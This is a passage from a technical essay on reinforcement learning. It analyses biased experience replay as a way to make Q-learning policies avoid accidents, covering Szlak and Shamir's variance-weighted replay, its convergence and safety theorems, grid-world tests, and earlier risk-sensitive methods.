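# Biased experience replay as a way to make reinforcement-learning policies safer, and the limits of its guarantees

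## How experience replay works, and what its sampling rule can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. With experience replay, a common addition, the program also records what followed its past actions and trains on samples from that record, often using the same event many times.

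Designers often sample the record evenly, or favour entries that seem likely to speed up learning. The choice of samples can also change what the program learns to do. If accidents appear in the training samples more often than they happen in the environment, the program may learn to avoid the actions that cause them, even where those actions yield more reward on average. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, proposed doing this on purpose. To the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously biased replay to change the character of the learned behaviour rather than to improve performance.

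### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount rate γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

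Reinforcement learning usually seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Because this is an average, a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance lowers it by only a thousandth of the loss the disaster would cause, and the best policy by this measure may well carry that risk.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, looks for that policy without knowing the probabilities. In its tabular form it keeps one number, the Q-value Q(s, a), for each state-action pair. The Q-value estimates the discounted future reward after taking action a in state s and then always choosing the action with the highest Q-value. Each time the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the update

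Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) ]

where max Q(s′, ·) is the highest Q-value among the actions available in s′, and the step size α lies between 0 and 1. The bracket is the target of the update. It combines the reward that has just arrived with the learner's current estimate of everything that will follow, and the old Q-value moves a fraction α of the way towards it.

Updates stop moving the table, on average, once every Q-value equals the mean of its own targets:

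Q(s, a) = mean over outcomes of [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) ]

A table with this property for every pair is a fixed point, and there is exactly one. If the largest difference between corresponding entries in two tables is d, replacing every entry in both with the mean of its targets leaves a difference of at most γd, because the rewards are the same and γ shrinks the differences between next-state values. Fixed points don't change in this step, so two different ones would still differ by d, which is impossible.

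Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, show that the learner reaches this fixed point with probability 1 under certain conditions. It must update every pair infinitely often. The step sizes for each pair must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The next states must follow the true probabilities. Regehr and Ayoub remark that the details of how the learner visits the pairs "should not matter" as long as the samples cover them well enough. This is why Q-learning can, in principle, train on transitions collected by an older and worse policy.

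### The replay buffer

Plain Q-learning uses each transition (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) for one update and then discards it. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, called this wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are harmful to repeat. He proposed storing the transitions and presenting them to the learning algorithm as if the agent were experiencing them again. This spreads credit and blame faster along a chain of actions. It works only if the environment stays roughly the same, because otherwise the old transitions no longer show what the agent's actions would do.

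Experience replay became a standard tool two decades later, when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained neural networks to play Atari games. In their 2015 paper, they described their success as "critically dependent" on replay, as Schaeffer (2022) recalls. Part of the reason is specific to neural networks. Consecutive observations in a game are nearly identical, and training a network on such correlated samples can be inefficient and unstable (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Sampling at random from a large store of past experience breaks up the runs of near-duplicates.

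*Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (Fujita, 2025) describes the typical implementation. The replay buffer is a fixed-capacity queue in which new transitions overwrite the oldest. At each training step, the learner draws a small batch at random, with every stored transition equally likely and repeats allowed. In Fujita's Atari experiments with this uniform rule, the buffer held up to a million transitions and each batch contained 32.

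Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) report in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* that uniform sampling remains a common default in continuous control, which includes tasks with simulated robots. They found that favouring recent transitions helps mainly when the learner replays few transitions per step of new experience. Like most work on sampling rules, theirs measured how efficiently the learner improves. Replay is now also used to train language models. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a buffer in which each entry is a complete episode, from the prompt to the reward.

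### Which biases move the fixed point

In a small example, one state has two actions, Risky and Safe, and the episode ends after either, so each action's Q-value is its mean reward. Risky gives +10 with probability 0.9 and −50, an accident, with probability 0.1, so its mean is 9 − 5 = +4. Safe always gives +2, so an ordinary learner picks Risky.

Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 transitions for each action, and 100 of the Risky ones are accidents. A designer might make each Risky transition three times as likely to be sampled as each Safe one. Risky transitions then make up three quarters of the training samples, but one in ten of them is still an accident, and Risky's Q-value still settles at +4. This is pair reweighting, which samples some state-action pairs more often than others but keeps the outcomes of each pair in their true proportions.

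Suppose instead that the designer makes each accident twice as likely to be sampled as any other transition. Accidents then make up 200/1,100, or about 18%, of the weight among Risky samples. The Q-value of Risky falls to about −0.9, and the learner picks Safe. This is outcome reweighting, in which some outcomes of the same state-action pair are overrepresented in the samples relative to how often they occur.

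The update rule shows that the difference is general. Any sampling rule splits into the probability w(s, a) of drawing a given pair and the probability w(r, s′ | s, a) of drawing a given outcome of that pair. With the step size held fixed, one draw from the buffer changes Q(s, a) on average by

α · w(s, a) · { Σ w(r, s′ | s, a) [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) ] − Q(s, a) }

where the sum runs over all outcomes of the pair. At a fixed point this change is zero. Since w(s, a) multiplies the whole expression, it drops out as long as it is positive: it affects how fast the entry moves and has no effect on where the entry comes to rest. The outcome probabilities sit inside the sum, and changing them changes the value at which the braces vanish. In a table, with every pair updated infinitely often, only outcome reweighting can therefore move the fixed point.

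A sampling rule that gives a state-action pair no weight leaves its Q-value where it started. In a neural network, pairs share parameters, so updating one pair's value also changes others, and reweighting the pairs may therefore change the learned values. To keep the speed of biased sampling without its effect on the values, a designer can attach importance weights, which cancel the over- or under-sampling of each transition.

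The shifted fixed point is the correct table for a different environment, called the effective environment, whose outcome probabilities are those of the training samples. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves this for learning from a fixed dataset. On such a dataset, Q-learning converges to the optimal values of a Markov decision process in which p(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of recorded transitions from (s, a) that lead to s′. The same argument covers a biased sampling rule if weighted counts replace plain ones. The paper also shows that the data give the correct value for a policy under every reward function only if the recorded probabilities match the true ones for every state-action pair the policy reaches. In a deterministic environment, one transition per pair is enough for this, and reweighting outcomes changes nothing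 because each pair has only one outcome.

Even uniform replay can give wrong estimates, because the buffer is a finite sample. If the learner has tried Risky only ten times, there is a 35% chance that the buffer holds no accident, which makes Risky look worth +10. There is a 26% chance that it holds two or more, which makes Risky look worth −2 or less. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay*, prove that tabular Q-learning with uniform replay still converges to the true optimal values if the learner keeps gathering fresh transitions at a sufficient rate. Their bound on the number of updates needed for convergence increases with heavier replay, because fresh data have to correct the errors that the recorded frequencies introduce.

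Replay bias can also make a policy less safe, even when nobody intends it. Lin described an action that brings a great penalty 80% of the time and no penalty otherwise. An agent that has just met the harmless outcome and trains on it many times will come to treat the action as harmless, because the repetition reweights the outcomes.

For the Risky/Safe example the turning point is easy to find. If accidents make up a share p of the Risky outcomes in the training samples, Risky looks worth

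10 (1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p

and this equals the +2 of Safe at p = 2/15, or about 0.133. The true rate is 0.1, so a modest tilt is enough: the choice flips once each accident is about 1.4 times as likely to come up as an ordinary outcome. The learner then gives up two points of average reward per choice and has no more accidents. With a slightly weaker tilt, the Q-value of Risky drops from +4 to just above +2, the policy stays as it was, and one choice in ten still ends in an accident. A large shift in the Q-values may thus buy no safety at all. When, then, does a biased sampling rule change the policy, and what can anyone promise about the policy that results?

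### Four meanings of "safe"

A safety guarantee needs a definition of safety, and researchers use several. Those surveyed in Szlak and Shamir's *Replay For Safety* include low variance, avoiding error states, good worst-case performance and meeting explicit constraints. Risky does badly by all of these definitions, though for different reasons.

Variance measures how widely rewards spread around their mean. For Risky it is 324, a typical deviation of 18 points, and for Safe it is zero. Szlak and Shamir object to simply penalising variance because it treats unusually high rewards the same as unusually low ones. By this measure, an action that usually gave +2 and occasionally gave +100 would look dangerous, while one that always gave −20 would look perfectly safe.

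An error state is one that the designer has marked as unacceptable, such as a crash, and safety then means a low probability of entering it. Here that probability is 0.1 for Risky and 0 for Safe. The worst-case criterion compares only the worst results, however unlikely, which are −50 for Risky and +2 for Safe. It would still rule out Risky if accidents happened once in a billion tries. Szlak and Shamir note that earlier work found this criterion overly pessimistic in some situations.

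A cost budget is an upper limit on expected harm, counted separately from reward. Suppose the limit is 0.05 accidents per choice. The best policy within that limit chooses Risky half the time and earns an average reward of +3. A learner that always takes the action with the higher Q-value will instead choose either Risky every time, which exceeds the budget, or Safe every time, which earns an average of one point less than the best policy within the budget. The share p is not defined in terms of the budget, so setting p does not set a limit on harm.

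### The final policy and the learning period

Each of these definitions can apply to the learned policy or to the learner's behaviour during training, and a method may do well on the first but badly on the second. Szlak and Shamir draw a similar division between methods that change what the learner optimises, for instance by subtracting a penalty for variance, and methods that use expert knowledge or demonstrations to restrict its exploration. Biased replay changes the distribution of outcomes over which the learner averages, but not the formal objective, so it affects the learned policy.

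Lin observed in 1992 that trial and error in a hostile environment can damage the learner, and that the faster it learns, the less damage it is likely to suffer. Replay can reduce this damage by shortening the period of trial and error. But no sampling rule can draw an accident that the buffer does not contain. In the Risky/Safe example, a learner that starts with an empty buffer must take Risky ten times, on average, to have one accident to replay, and it receives the full −50 for that accident.

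Szlak and Shamir's convergence theorem for biased replay also requires the learner to try every action, including Risky, infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often. The learner may try Risky more and more rarely, but as long as training continues in the real environment, it will have further accidents, even after the Q-values have come to favour Safe. To avoid them, a designer has to get the accident records elsewhere, for example from a simulator, or prevent the learner from taking Risky at all.

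## Variance-weighted replay: the algorithm and what it converges to

In each iteration of the algorithm in Szlak and Shamir's *Replay For Safety*, with probability v, the learner draws one transition from the buffer and applies the ordinary Q-learning update to it. Otherwise, it takes an action in the real environment, updates the Q-value of the state-action pair it just tried, and stores the new transition. All of the bias comes from how the learner samples the buffer, because the buffer stores only real transitions and so, apart from chance, holds accidents in their true proportion.

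In their companion paper on uniform replay, Szlak and Shamir used a fixed schedule of M replay updates after every K steps. The probability v corresponds to M/(M + K).

### The sampling rule

Szlak and Shamir prove convergence for a whole class of sampling rules, and show in a lemma that one particular rule belongs to the class. Under this rule, the probability of drawing the transition (s, a, r, s′) is a product of three factors:

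[ Var(s, a) / Σ Var ] × [ exp(−βr) / Σ exp(−βr′) ] × 1/N

Var(s, a) is the variance of the pair's rewards, and the first sum runs over all pairs. The second sum runs over the distinct rewards the learner has seen for the pair. N is the number of next states to choose from, all equally likely. The first factor selects pairs with erratic rewards, and the second favours their low rewards, more strongly as β grows.

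In the Risky/Safe example, Risky gives a reward of +10 or, one time in ten, −50, and Safe always gives +2. Safe's reward has no variance, so the first factor is 0 for Safe and 1 for Risky, and the learner replays only Risky. Accidents then make up a share 1/(1 + exp(−60β)) of the replays, which is 95% at β = 0.05.

Even at β = 0, accidents have a share of one half, five times their true rate, because the second factor counts distinct rewards and ignores how often each occurred. The 900 payments of +10 therefore weigh as much as the 100 accidents. Only a negative β, about −0.037, would reproduce the true proportions. The share also depends on how precisely rewards are recorded. If sensor noise made every recorded reward slightly different, there would be about 900 distinct rewards near +10 and 100 near −50, and β = 0 would give accidents their true share of 10%.

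The uniform choice among next states has a similar effect. A next state that followed the action once in a thousand tries gets the same weight as one that followed it the other 999 times. This can make the action look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the rare state is more or less valuable than the common one.

Variance is also an imperfect measure of danger. Suppose that another action, elsewhere in the environment, gives a reward of +100 or 0 with equal probability. It never gives a negative reward, but its variance is 2,500, compared with 324 for Risky, so it gets 89% of the replays. With a large β, those replays contain only the zero rewards. If they make up half of all updates to the pair, its Q-value falls from 50 to 25, and the learner would choose a guaranteed reward of 30 instead. Szlak and Shamir object that penalising variance treats unusually high rewards like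 unusually low ones, but their own method of choosing which pairs to replay partly shares this problem.

The rule can also miss a danger completely. The first factor uses the variance of the immediate reward, but some actions do their harm a step later. Suppose an action always gives a reward of 0 but leads, one time in ten, to a state whose only exit always gives a reward of −50. Neither state-action pair has any variance in its reward, so the rule never replays either, and the Q-values stay at their unbiased level. For the rule to cover this accident, the designer would have to assign the −50 to the first action whenever it leads to that state.

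### The effective environment

A pair's Q-value receives two streams of updates, one from real steps and one from replay. Let ρ(s, a) be the fraction that comes from replay, the pair's replay share. The outcomes that the learner sees for the pair then have the probabilities

p̃(r, s′ | s, a) = ρ(s, a) · w(r, s′ | s, a) + (1 − ρ(s, a)) · p(r, s′ | s, a)

where w(r, s′ | s, a) is the probability of an outcome when the learner replays the pair, and p(r, s′ | s, a) is its true probability. These p̃ define the effective environment. Its Q-values are the fixed point of the operation H, which replaces every entry of a table with the mean of its targets:

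(HQ)(s, a) = Σ p̃(r, s′ | s, a) [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) ]

### Theorem 1, step by step

The sampling rule changes during training because the recorded variances change and the learner observes new rewards and next states. The mean update at iteration t therefore follows an operation H_t, which may differ from the previous one. The Q-values still converge, provided that the sampling rule converges (Szlak and Shamir, Theorem 1).

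Like the mean update of ordinary Q-learning, every H_t is a contraction, meaning that it reduces the distance between any two tables to at most γ times its previous value. This requires only that each pair's outcome probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, which remains true after any reweighting.

If the sampling probabilities converge, the operations H_t converge to H. For each state-action pair, consider the sum of the absolute differences between the outcome probabilities at iteration t and their limits, and let D_t be the largest such sum. Every target has absolute value at most R + γ‖Q‖, where R is the largest absolute reward and ‖Q‖ is the largest absolute entry in the table. The tables H_tQ and HQ therefore differ by at most D_t (R + γ‖Q‖) in any entry. Because D_t goes to zero, this bound shrinks to zero relative to R + γ‖Q‖.

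One can now write each update as

Q ← (1 − α) Q + α [ HQ + noise + u_t ]

where the noise averages zero and u_t = H_tQ − HQ is the error from using a sampling rule that has not yet settled. A general theorem by Dimitri Bertsekas covers iterations of this form. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, state it with its conditions. The step sizes must shrink at the usual rates, the variance of the noise may grow no faster than the square of the table's size, and u_t must be at most θ_t (‖Q‖ + 1) for some θ_t that goes to zero. The bound in the previous paragraph has this form. The table therefore converges, with probability 1, to the fixed point of H.

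The variance-weighted rule meets the condition if rewards and next states can take only finitely many values and the learner keeps trying every pair. Eventually every possible reward and next state has occurred at least once, after which the second and third factors stay constant. The first factor converges too, because the recorded variances approach the true ones as the record grows.

### When the limit is the true optimum

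The fixed point of H is the table of true optimal values if p̃ equals p for every pair. This happens either when the learner replays each pair's outcomes in their true proportions, however often it replays the pair, or when the replay share of every pair with distorted outcomes tends to zero.

Uniform replay falls under the first case in the long run, because fresh transitions correct the recorded proportions. Under the variance-weighted rule, the distortion persists and changes the policy. A designer who wants to use replay to change the learned policy therefore has to give up convergence to the original optimum.

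The contraction property also limits how far the bias can shift the Q-values in the table. Let e be the largest change the bias makes to any pair's mean target when the targets are computed with the true optimal values for the next states. The distance x between the old and new fixed points then satisfies x ≤ γx + e, so x is at most e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a bias that changes mean targets by one point can shift a Q-value by up to ten points, because the bias is added again at every later step. In a long task, even a small bias can therefore change decisions far from the accident.

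### How large the replay share is

Over n iterations, the learner replays the pair (s, a) about n · v · w(s, a) times, where w(s, a) is the probability that a replay draws this pair. It also takes action a in state s about n · (1 − v) · d(s, a) times, where d(s, a) is the online visit frequency, the fraction of real steps spent on the pair. The replay share is the first count divided by the sum of both:

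ρ(s, a) = v w(s, a) / ( v w(s, a) + (1 − v) d(s, a) )

Equations 1 to 4 in *Replay For Safety*, and the proof in its appendix 7.4, appear to have a 1 where d(s, a) should be. This correction is based only on the count above, not on anything published by Szlak and Shamir or others. The 1 would be right only if the learner took the same action in the same state at every real step. Otherwise the formula mixes two kinds of probability, because w(s, a) is the chance of drawing this pair out of all pairs, while using 1 is correct only when the real step is already known to involve this pair.

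In the example, the difference is large. Let v = 0.5, with w = 1 for Risky. The value of Risky is then 4(1 − ρ) plus ρ times the mean replayed reward. That mean is −50 if the learner replays only accidents and −20 under the variance-weighted rule at β = 0.

| Online visit frequency of Risky | Replay share | Value, replaying only accidents | Value at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the paper's formula) | 0.50 | −23 | −8 |
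| 0.5 (actions chosen at random) | 0.67 | −32 | −12 |
| 0.05 (Safe preferred, 10% random choices) | 0.95 | −47 | −19 |
| towards 0 | towards 1 | towards −50 | towards −20 |

An avoided action looks worse and worse to the learner. Once the learner prefers Safe, it rarely tries Risky, but replays of Risky continue at the same rate and increasingly outweigh its ordinary outcomes.

The values in the last row no longer depend on the true probability of an accident. An action that pays +10 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −50 in the remaining one averages 9.94, but if the learner avoids it, the rule at β = 0 moves its value towards −20, the same as for Risky. Even when the learner chooses the action in 95% of real steps, with v = 0.5, its value is still about −5, so the learner switches to an action that always pays +2. At this setting the rule is close to the worst-case criterion and, like it, too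 pessimistic.

The two formulas also give very different results in larger environments. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, all with the same variance and all visited equally often, so w and d are both 0.001. With v = 0.5, the paper's formula gives a replay share of about 0.001, and replaying only accidents would lower the value of an action like Risky from +4 only to about +3.95. The corrected formula gives a share of 0.5, which would lower the value to −23. Biased replay is therefore a far stronger intervention than the published formula implies. This makes it more promising as a way to steer policies, but its strength is harder to set in advance.

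### When the limit depends on the learner's own choices

The visit frequency d depends on what the learner has learned. In the earlier example, with only accidents replayed, a replay probability of v = 0.03, and 10% random choices, a learner that prefers Risky picks it in 95% of real steps. The replay share is then about 0.03 and Risky is worth about +2.3. This exceeds the value of Safe, so the learner continues to prefer Risky. A learner that prefers Safe picks Risky in only 5% of real steps, which makes the replay share 0.38 and the value of Risky about −17, so it continues to prefer Safe. Which preference the learner settles on can depend on whether an accident happened early. The paper's formula gives a single value of +2.38 and predicts that the learner will prefer Risky.

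In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study a related situation, in which the environment's rewards and transitions depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. For example, a self-driving car's cautious policy leads other drivers to cut in front of it. They prove that a learner whose values become accurate in the limit, and which comes to choose its highest-valued actions, can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, under which every action it chooses is optimal given that it follows this policy. There may be several such policies. In a coordination game against an opponent that samples its action from the same policy, there are three: always playing the first option, always playing the second, or mixing the two in a certain ratio. The example above has the same structure, with always Risky, always Safe, and a mixture in which Risky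 makes up about 80% of choices and the two actions have equal value. However, in that example the accident rate in the real environment stays the same, and only the share of accidents in the training samples depends on the policy.

Bell and colleagues also describe environments where the learner cannot settle on any policy. Biased replay can cause this if it exaggerates good outcomes. Suppose an action is worth 1 on average, but the learner replays only its best result, a reward of 10, and v is 0.05. While the learner uses the action regularly, it looks worth about 1.5, so the learner abandons it for Safe, which gives +2. After the learner has neglected the action for a while, it looks worth about 5.6, so the learner takes it up again. The variance-weighted rule favours low rewards, which counteracts this exaggeration, but it also chooses uniformly among next states, which can give too much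 weight to a rare and valuable one.

Theorem 1 therefore requires both the sampling rule and the replay shares to converge, and the shares depend on the visit frequencies. If a fixed policy collects the real transitions, these frequencies normally converge and the proof holds with the corrected share. If the learner acts on its current Q-values, the convergence of the frequencies must be proved separately, and the limit may not be unique.

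Visit frequencies also affect the limit when a learner maximises average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, though for a different reason. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) proves that Q-learning for this objective, with one step size shared by all state-action pairs, converges to a "wrong target" unless the learner visits all pairs equally often. Q-values in this setting matter only up to a common constant, so the table counts as settled once all entries change at the same rate, and an entry's rate depends on how often the learner updates it. Adapting the step size to each pair addresses this problem but would not fix biased replay, which mixes real and replayed outcomes of the same pair in the wrong ratio. A step size that treats both kinds of outcome alike leaves that ratio unchanged.

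A designer could fix the ratio directly, for instance by replaying each pair in proportion to its visit frequency. With w(s, a) = d(s, a), the frequencies cancel and the replay share is v for every pair. The bias then has a known strength, but the learner can no longer concentrate its replays on the pairs with the highest variance.

Similarly, if the designer wants the bias to fade, the probability of replaying a pair has to fall faster than the probability of trying it. Lowering v to zero is not enough. For example, if v falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of steps, and the probability of trying Risky falls as 1/n, then replays of Risky outnumber real tries by a growing factor, and the replay share goes to 1.

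### Exploration without end

Theorem 1 requires that the learner never stop trying the dangerous action. This is the first of two conditions in a definition by Singh and colleagues. The second is that the learner's choices become greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of picking anything but the highest-valued action goes to zero. They call learners that meet both conditions GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration".

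One GLIE method makes a random choice with probability c/n on the n-th visit to a state, where c lies between 0 and 1. Suppose c = 0.5 and Safe has had the higher Q-value from the start. In the first million real choices, the learner then picks Risky 3.6 times and has 0.36 accidents on average. Each tenfold increase in the number of choices adds about 0.6 picks of Risky, so the expected number of accidents grows without limit, but very slowly. A learner that keeps making 10% of its choices at random picks Risky 50,000 times in the same million choices and has 5,000 accidents on average.

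To bound the speed of learning under uniform replay, Szlak and Shamir assume that the learner visits every state-action pair at least once in every block of a fixed number of iterations. In a problem with two pairs and blocks of 20 iterations, the learner takes Risky at least 50,000 times per million iterations. Szlak and Shamir remark that such assumptions are generally essential to the theory of Q-learning. The sparse schedule in the previous paragraph satisfies the condition of Theorem 1 but not this assumption, so the bound doesn't guarantee how soon the learner will learn Risky's value accurately.

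All of this assumes that the learner survives its accidents. Singh and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other, because effective learning requires many returns to each state. A crash that destroys the robot violates this assumption. If the accident in the example were fatal, the learner with c = 0.5 would have a 70% chance of surviving its first million choices, and that chance would approach zero as the number of choices grew.

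Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents whose performance approaches the optimum in every environment that a computer could simulate, including those with irreversible mistakes. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If the true environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for being unable to bring about its own destruction. Tabular Q-learning does not meet their standard of optimality, so the theorem does not cover it, but its endless exploration creates the same problem. Cohen and colleagues argue that the usual assumption of recoverable mistakes may have misled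 research on safe exploration, since it removes the danger from the problem. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero.

Biased replay also inherits a weakness from Q-learning, whose update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, as if the learner would never choose randomly there. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states in which one route leads past a penalized action. Without exploration, this route is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. If the learner explores half the time, it will sometimes take the penalized action by chance, and the alternative becomes the better route, at 58.8 against 58.6. SARSA accounts for this because its update uses the action the learner actually chooses next, but Q-learning still gives the dangerous route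 the higher value. Biased replay can lower the value of the penalized action itself, but while a better action remains available in that state, the highest Q-value there does not change, and neither does the value of the route that leads to it.

A designer could set the theorem aside and let the learner stop trying Risky after its first accident. If the buffer then holds at least one reward of each kind, the variance-weighted rule at β = 0 brings the value of Risky to −20, and a larger β brings it lower. The learner then always chooses Safe. But it would also give up the action that goes wrong once in a thousand times after that action's first accident. Before the first accident, the buffer contains only rewards of +10 for Risky. No pair has any variance, so the first factor of the rule is zero divided by zero, and the designer has to supply a default.

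## Variance-weighted replay: its safety theorem and two grid-world tests

Theorem 1 proves that biased replay converges, but not that the resulting policy is safer. Szlak and Shamir address safety in a second theorem about the variance-weighted rule, which concentrates replays on the state-action pairs with the most variable rewards and on each pair's lowest rewards.

### Theorem 2

The theorem supposes that a single pair (s, a) holds nearly all the reward variance in the environment:

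Var(s, a) / Σ Var ≈ 1

Almost every replay then draws this pair of a state and an action a. The pair's Q-value falls below its ordinary value, and the learner switches to another action b in the same state if b's ordinary value is within a stated gap of a's.

The effective environment shows where such a gap comes from. Let m be the true mean reward of the pair, and let m_β be its mean reward under replay:

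m_β = Σ r exp(−βr) / Σ exp(−βr)

where both sums run over the distinct rewards on record. If a fraction ρ of the pair's updates comes from replay, the bias lowers its mean reward by ρ(m − m_β). Suppose for simplicity that replay doesn't distort the choice of next states and that neither action leads back to s. With Q* for the true optimal values, the learner then switches when

Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) < ρ (m − m_β)

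Risky has m = +4 and Safe has m = +2. At β = 5, almost every replay of Risky is an accident, so m_β = −50 for Risky. With a replay probability of v = 0.5, the replay share ρ is at least one half. The right-hand side of the inequality is then at least 27, while the left-hand side is only 2, so the learner switches to Safe.

The condition on the variance keeps the alternative action, b, out of the replays, so b keeps its ordinary value while the value of a falls. β also has to be large enough. For example, an action might give a reward of −50 nine times in ten and +10 otherwise, for a mean of −44. At β = 0, replay weights both rewards equally, which raises the mean to −20 and makes this bad action look better. Replay lowers the action's value only if β is above about 0.037.

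### When the learner does not switch

The theorem does not support Szlak and Shamir's remark that if the learner keeps its original action, that action was not dangerous, because a large reward can outweigh a disaster. Suppose an action gives a reward of +1,000 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Its accidents are as frequent and as severe as Risky's. If half of its updates replay only accidents, its value falls from 895 to 422.5, still far above Safe's +2. The learner would switch to Safe only if replay supplied more than about 94% of the updates.

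A learner may also stay with a dangerous action because the alternative is worse. If Safe always gave a reward of −100, no amount of replay could lower Risky's estimated value below Safe's. Or the bias may be too weak. At v = 0.01, a learner that takes Risky in 95% of real steps values it at about 3.4 and never switches, even though the accidents are the same as before.

The remark would be true if "dangerous" meant "worse than the alternative after the bias is applied". But a designer who wants to prevent the robot from crashing, or keep crashes within a set limit, can't conclude that there was nothing to avoid just because the policy didn't change.

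### The two grid worlds

Szlak and Shamir tested the rule on two small grids, with v = 0.5, β = 5 and 50,000 episodes of training on each.

The first grid has 4 by 5 cells and a goal with a reward of 150. Some transitions give +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Their average reward is +20, so an ordinary learner treats them as a bonus, although a route that crosses three of them has a 78% chance of at least one loss of 100. The second grid is a cliff world of 4 by 6 cells, where the learner has to reach a goal without falling off an edge and slips with a probability of 10%. The reward is −12 for a fall and +10 for reaching the goal.

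With variance-weighted replay, the learned policy avoided the random rewards on the first grid and kept away from the edge on the second. The evidence is pictures of the grids, with an arrow in each cell showing the learned action. Szlak and Shamir don't report accident rates, returns, repeated runs or the discount factor.

The arrows show that the policy changed in the intended direction, but not how often the agent still falls when it slips, how much average reward it gives up, or how many accidents it had during its 50,000 training episodes. Repeated runs would matter more here than for ordinary Q-learning, because an early accident can determine which policy the learner settles on.

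The discount factor γ determines how hard the tests are. On the first grid, if the learner can cross a random transition every second step, doing so forever is worth 20/(1 − γ²). When γ is above about 0.93, this exceeds 150, so an ordinary learner would keep collecting random rewards instead of finishing.

In a simplified version of the cliff test, the short route runs four steps along the edge, with a 2.5% chance of falling at each step, and a safe detour takes two more steps. A fall ends the episode. An ordinary learner walks along the edge only if γ is between about 0.57 and 0.85. At a higher γ, the two extra steps reduce the return too little to justify the risk, and at a lower γ, the goal is discounted too heavily to justify it. At γ = 0.9, the ordinary learner would take the detour even without a safety method.

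Other work on cliff worlds has used stricter checks. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) computes the exact best policies for a slippery cliff under the normal transition probabilities and under the worst ones considered. The first policy follows the edge despite the small chance of a fall, and the second stays away from the edge. A learned policy can be judged against these two. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) states its discount factor, 0.9, and compares the learned Q-values on a small cliff with a high-accuracy solution. The same check would work for biased replay if one measured the replay shares, solved the effective environment exactly, and compared the learned result with that solution.

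### The two older methods

Szlak and Shamir compared their rule with two earlier methods, each of which produced the safe policy on one grid and failed on the other.

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) changed the size of the updates. Their learner multiplies the error by 1 − κ when an outcome is better than the current Q-value and by 1 + κ when it is worse, with κ between 0 and 1 for a cautious learner. Bad surprises count (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) times as much as good ones. For Risky, this has the same effect on the fixed point as replaying accidents that many times as often, and the learner switches to Safe at κ ≈ 0.16, where the factor is about 1.4. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, which generalises the approach, likewise finds that transforming the errors in effect transforms the transition probabilities as well as the rewards.

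This method failed on the cliff, probably because falls are rare. The factor multiplies an outcome's true frequency, so rarer outcomes need a larger κ. To give a bad outcome half of the total weight, κ must be 0.2 if the outcome occurs 40% of the time, as on the first grid, 0.8 if it occurs 10% of the time, and 0.95 if it occurs 2.5% of the time. A setting that works on the first grid can therefore be much too weak for the cliff.

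κ can also be too large. It applies to every state-action pair, so as it approaches 1, the learner comes to judge every action by its worst outcome. If slips can go in any direction, every route could end in a fall, and the detour loses much of its advantage. Only comparing several values of κ could show whether a poor result comes from the method or from a bad choice of κ.

Gaskett proposed the second method in 2003. It belongs to a family that *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) classifies under the worst-case criterion. The survey illustrates the criterion with an example by Heger in which, apart from a later reward common to both, one policy averages 311 points but can end with 44, while the other always earns 310. The second policy is better under this criterion.

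Heger's own algorithm, from 1994, makes the update

Q(s, a) ← min( Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, ·) )

In this algorithm a Q-value can only fall, so the learner has to start with high values, and a single accident permanently lowers the value of Risky to −50. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested the algorithm on a cliff world with random outcomes and found it extremely pessimistic.

Gaskett's alternative is milder. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, describe one of their own methods as comparable to it. Its target is

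r + γ [ (1 − b) max Q(s′, ·) + b min Q(s′, ·) ]

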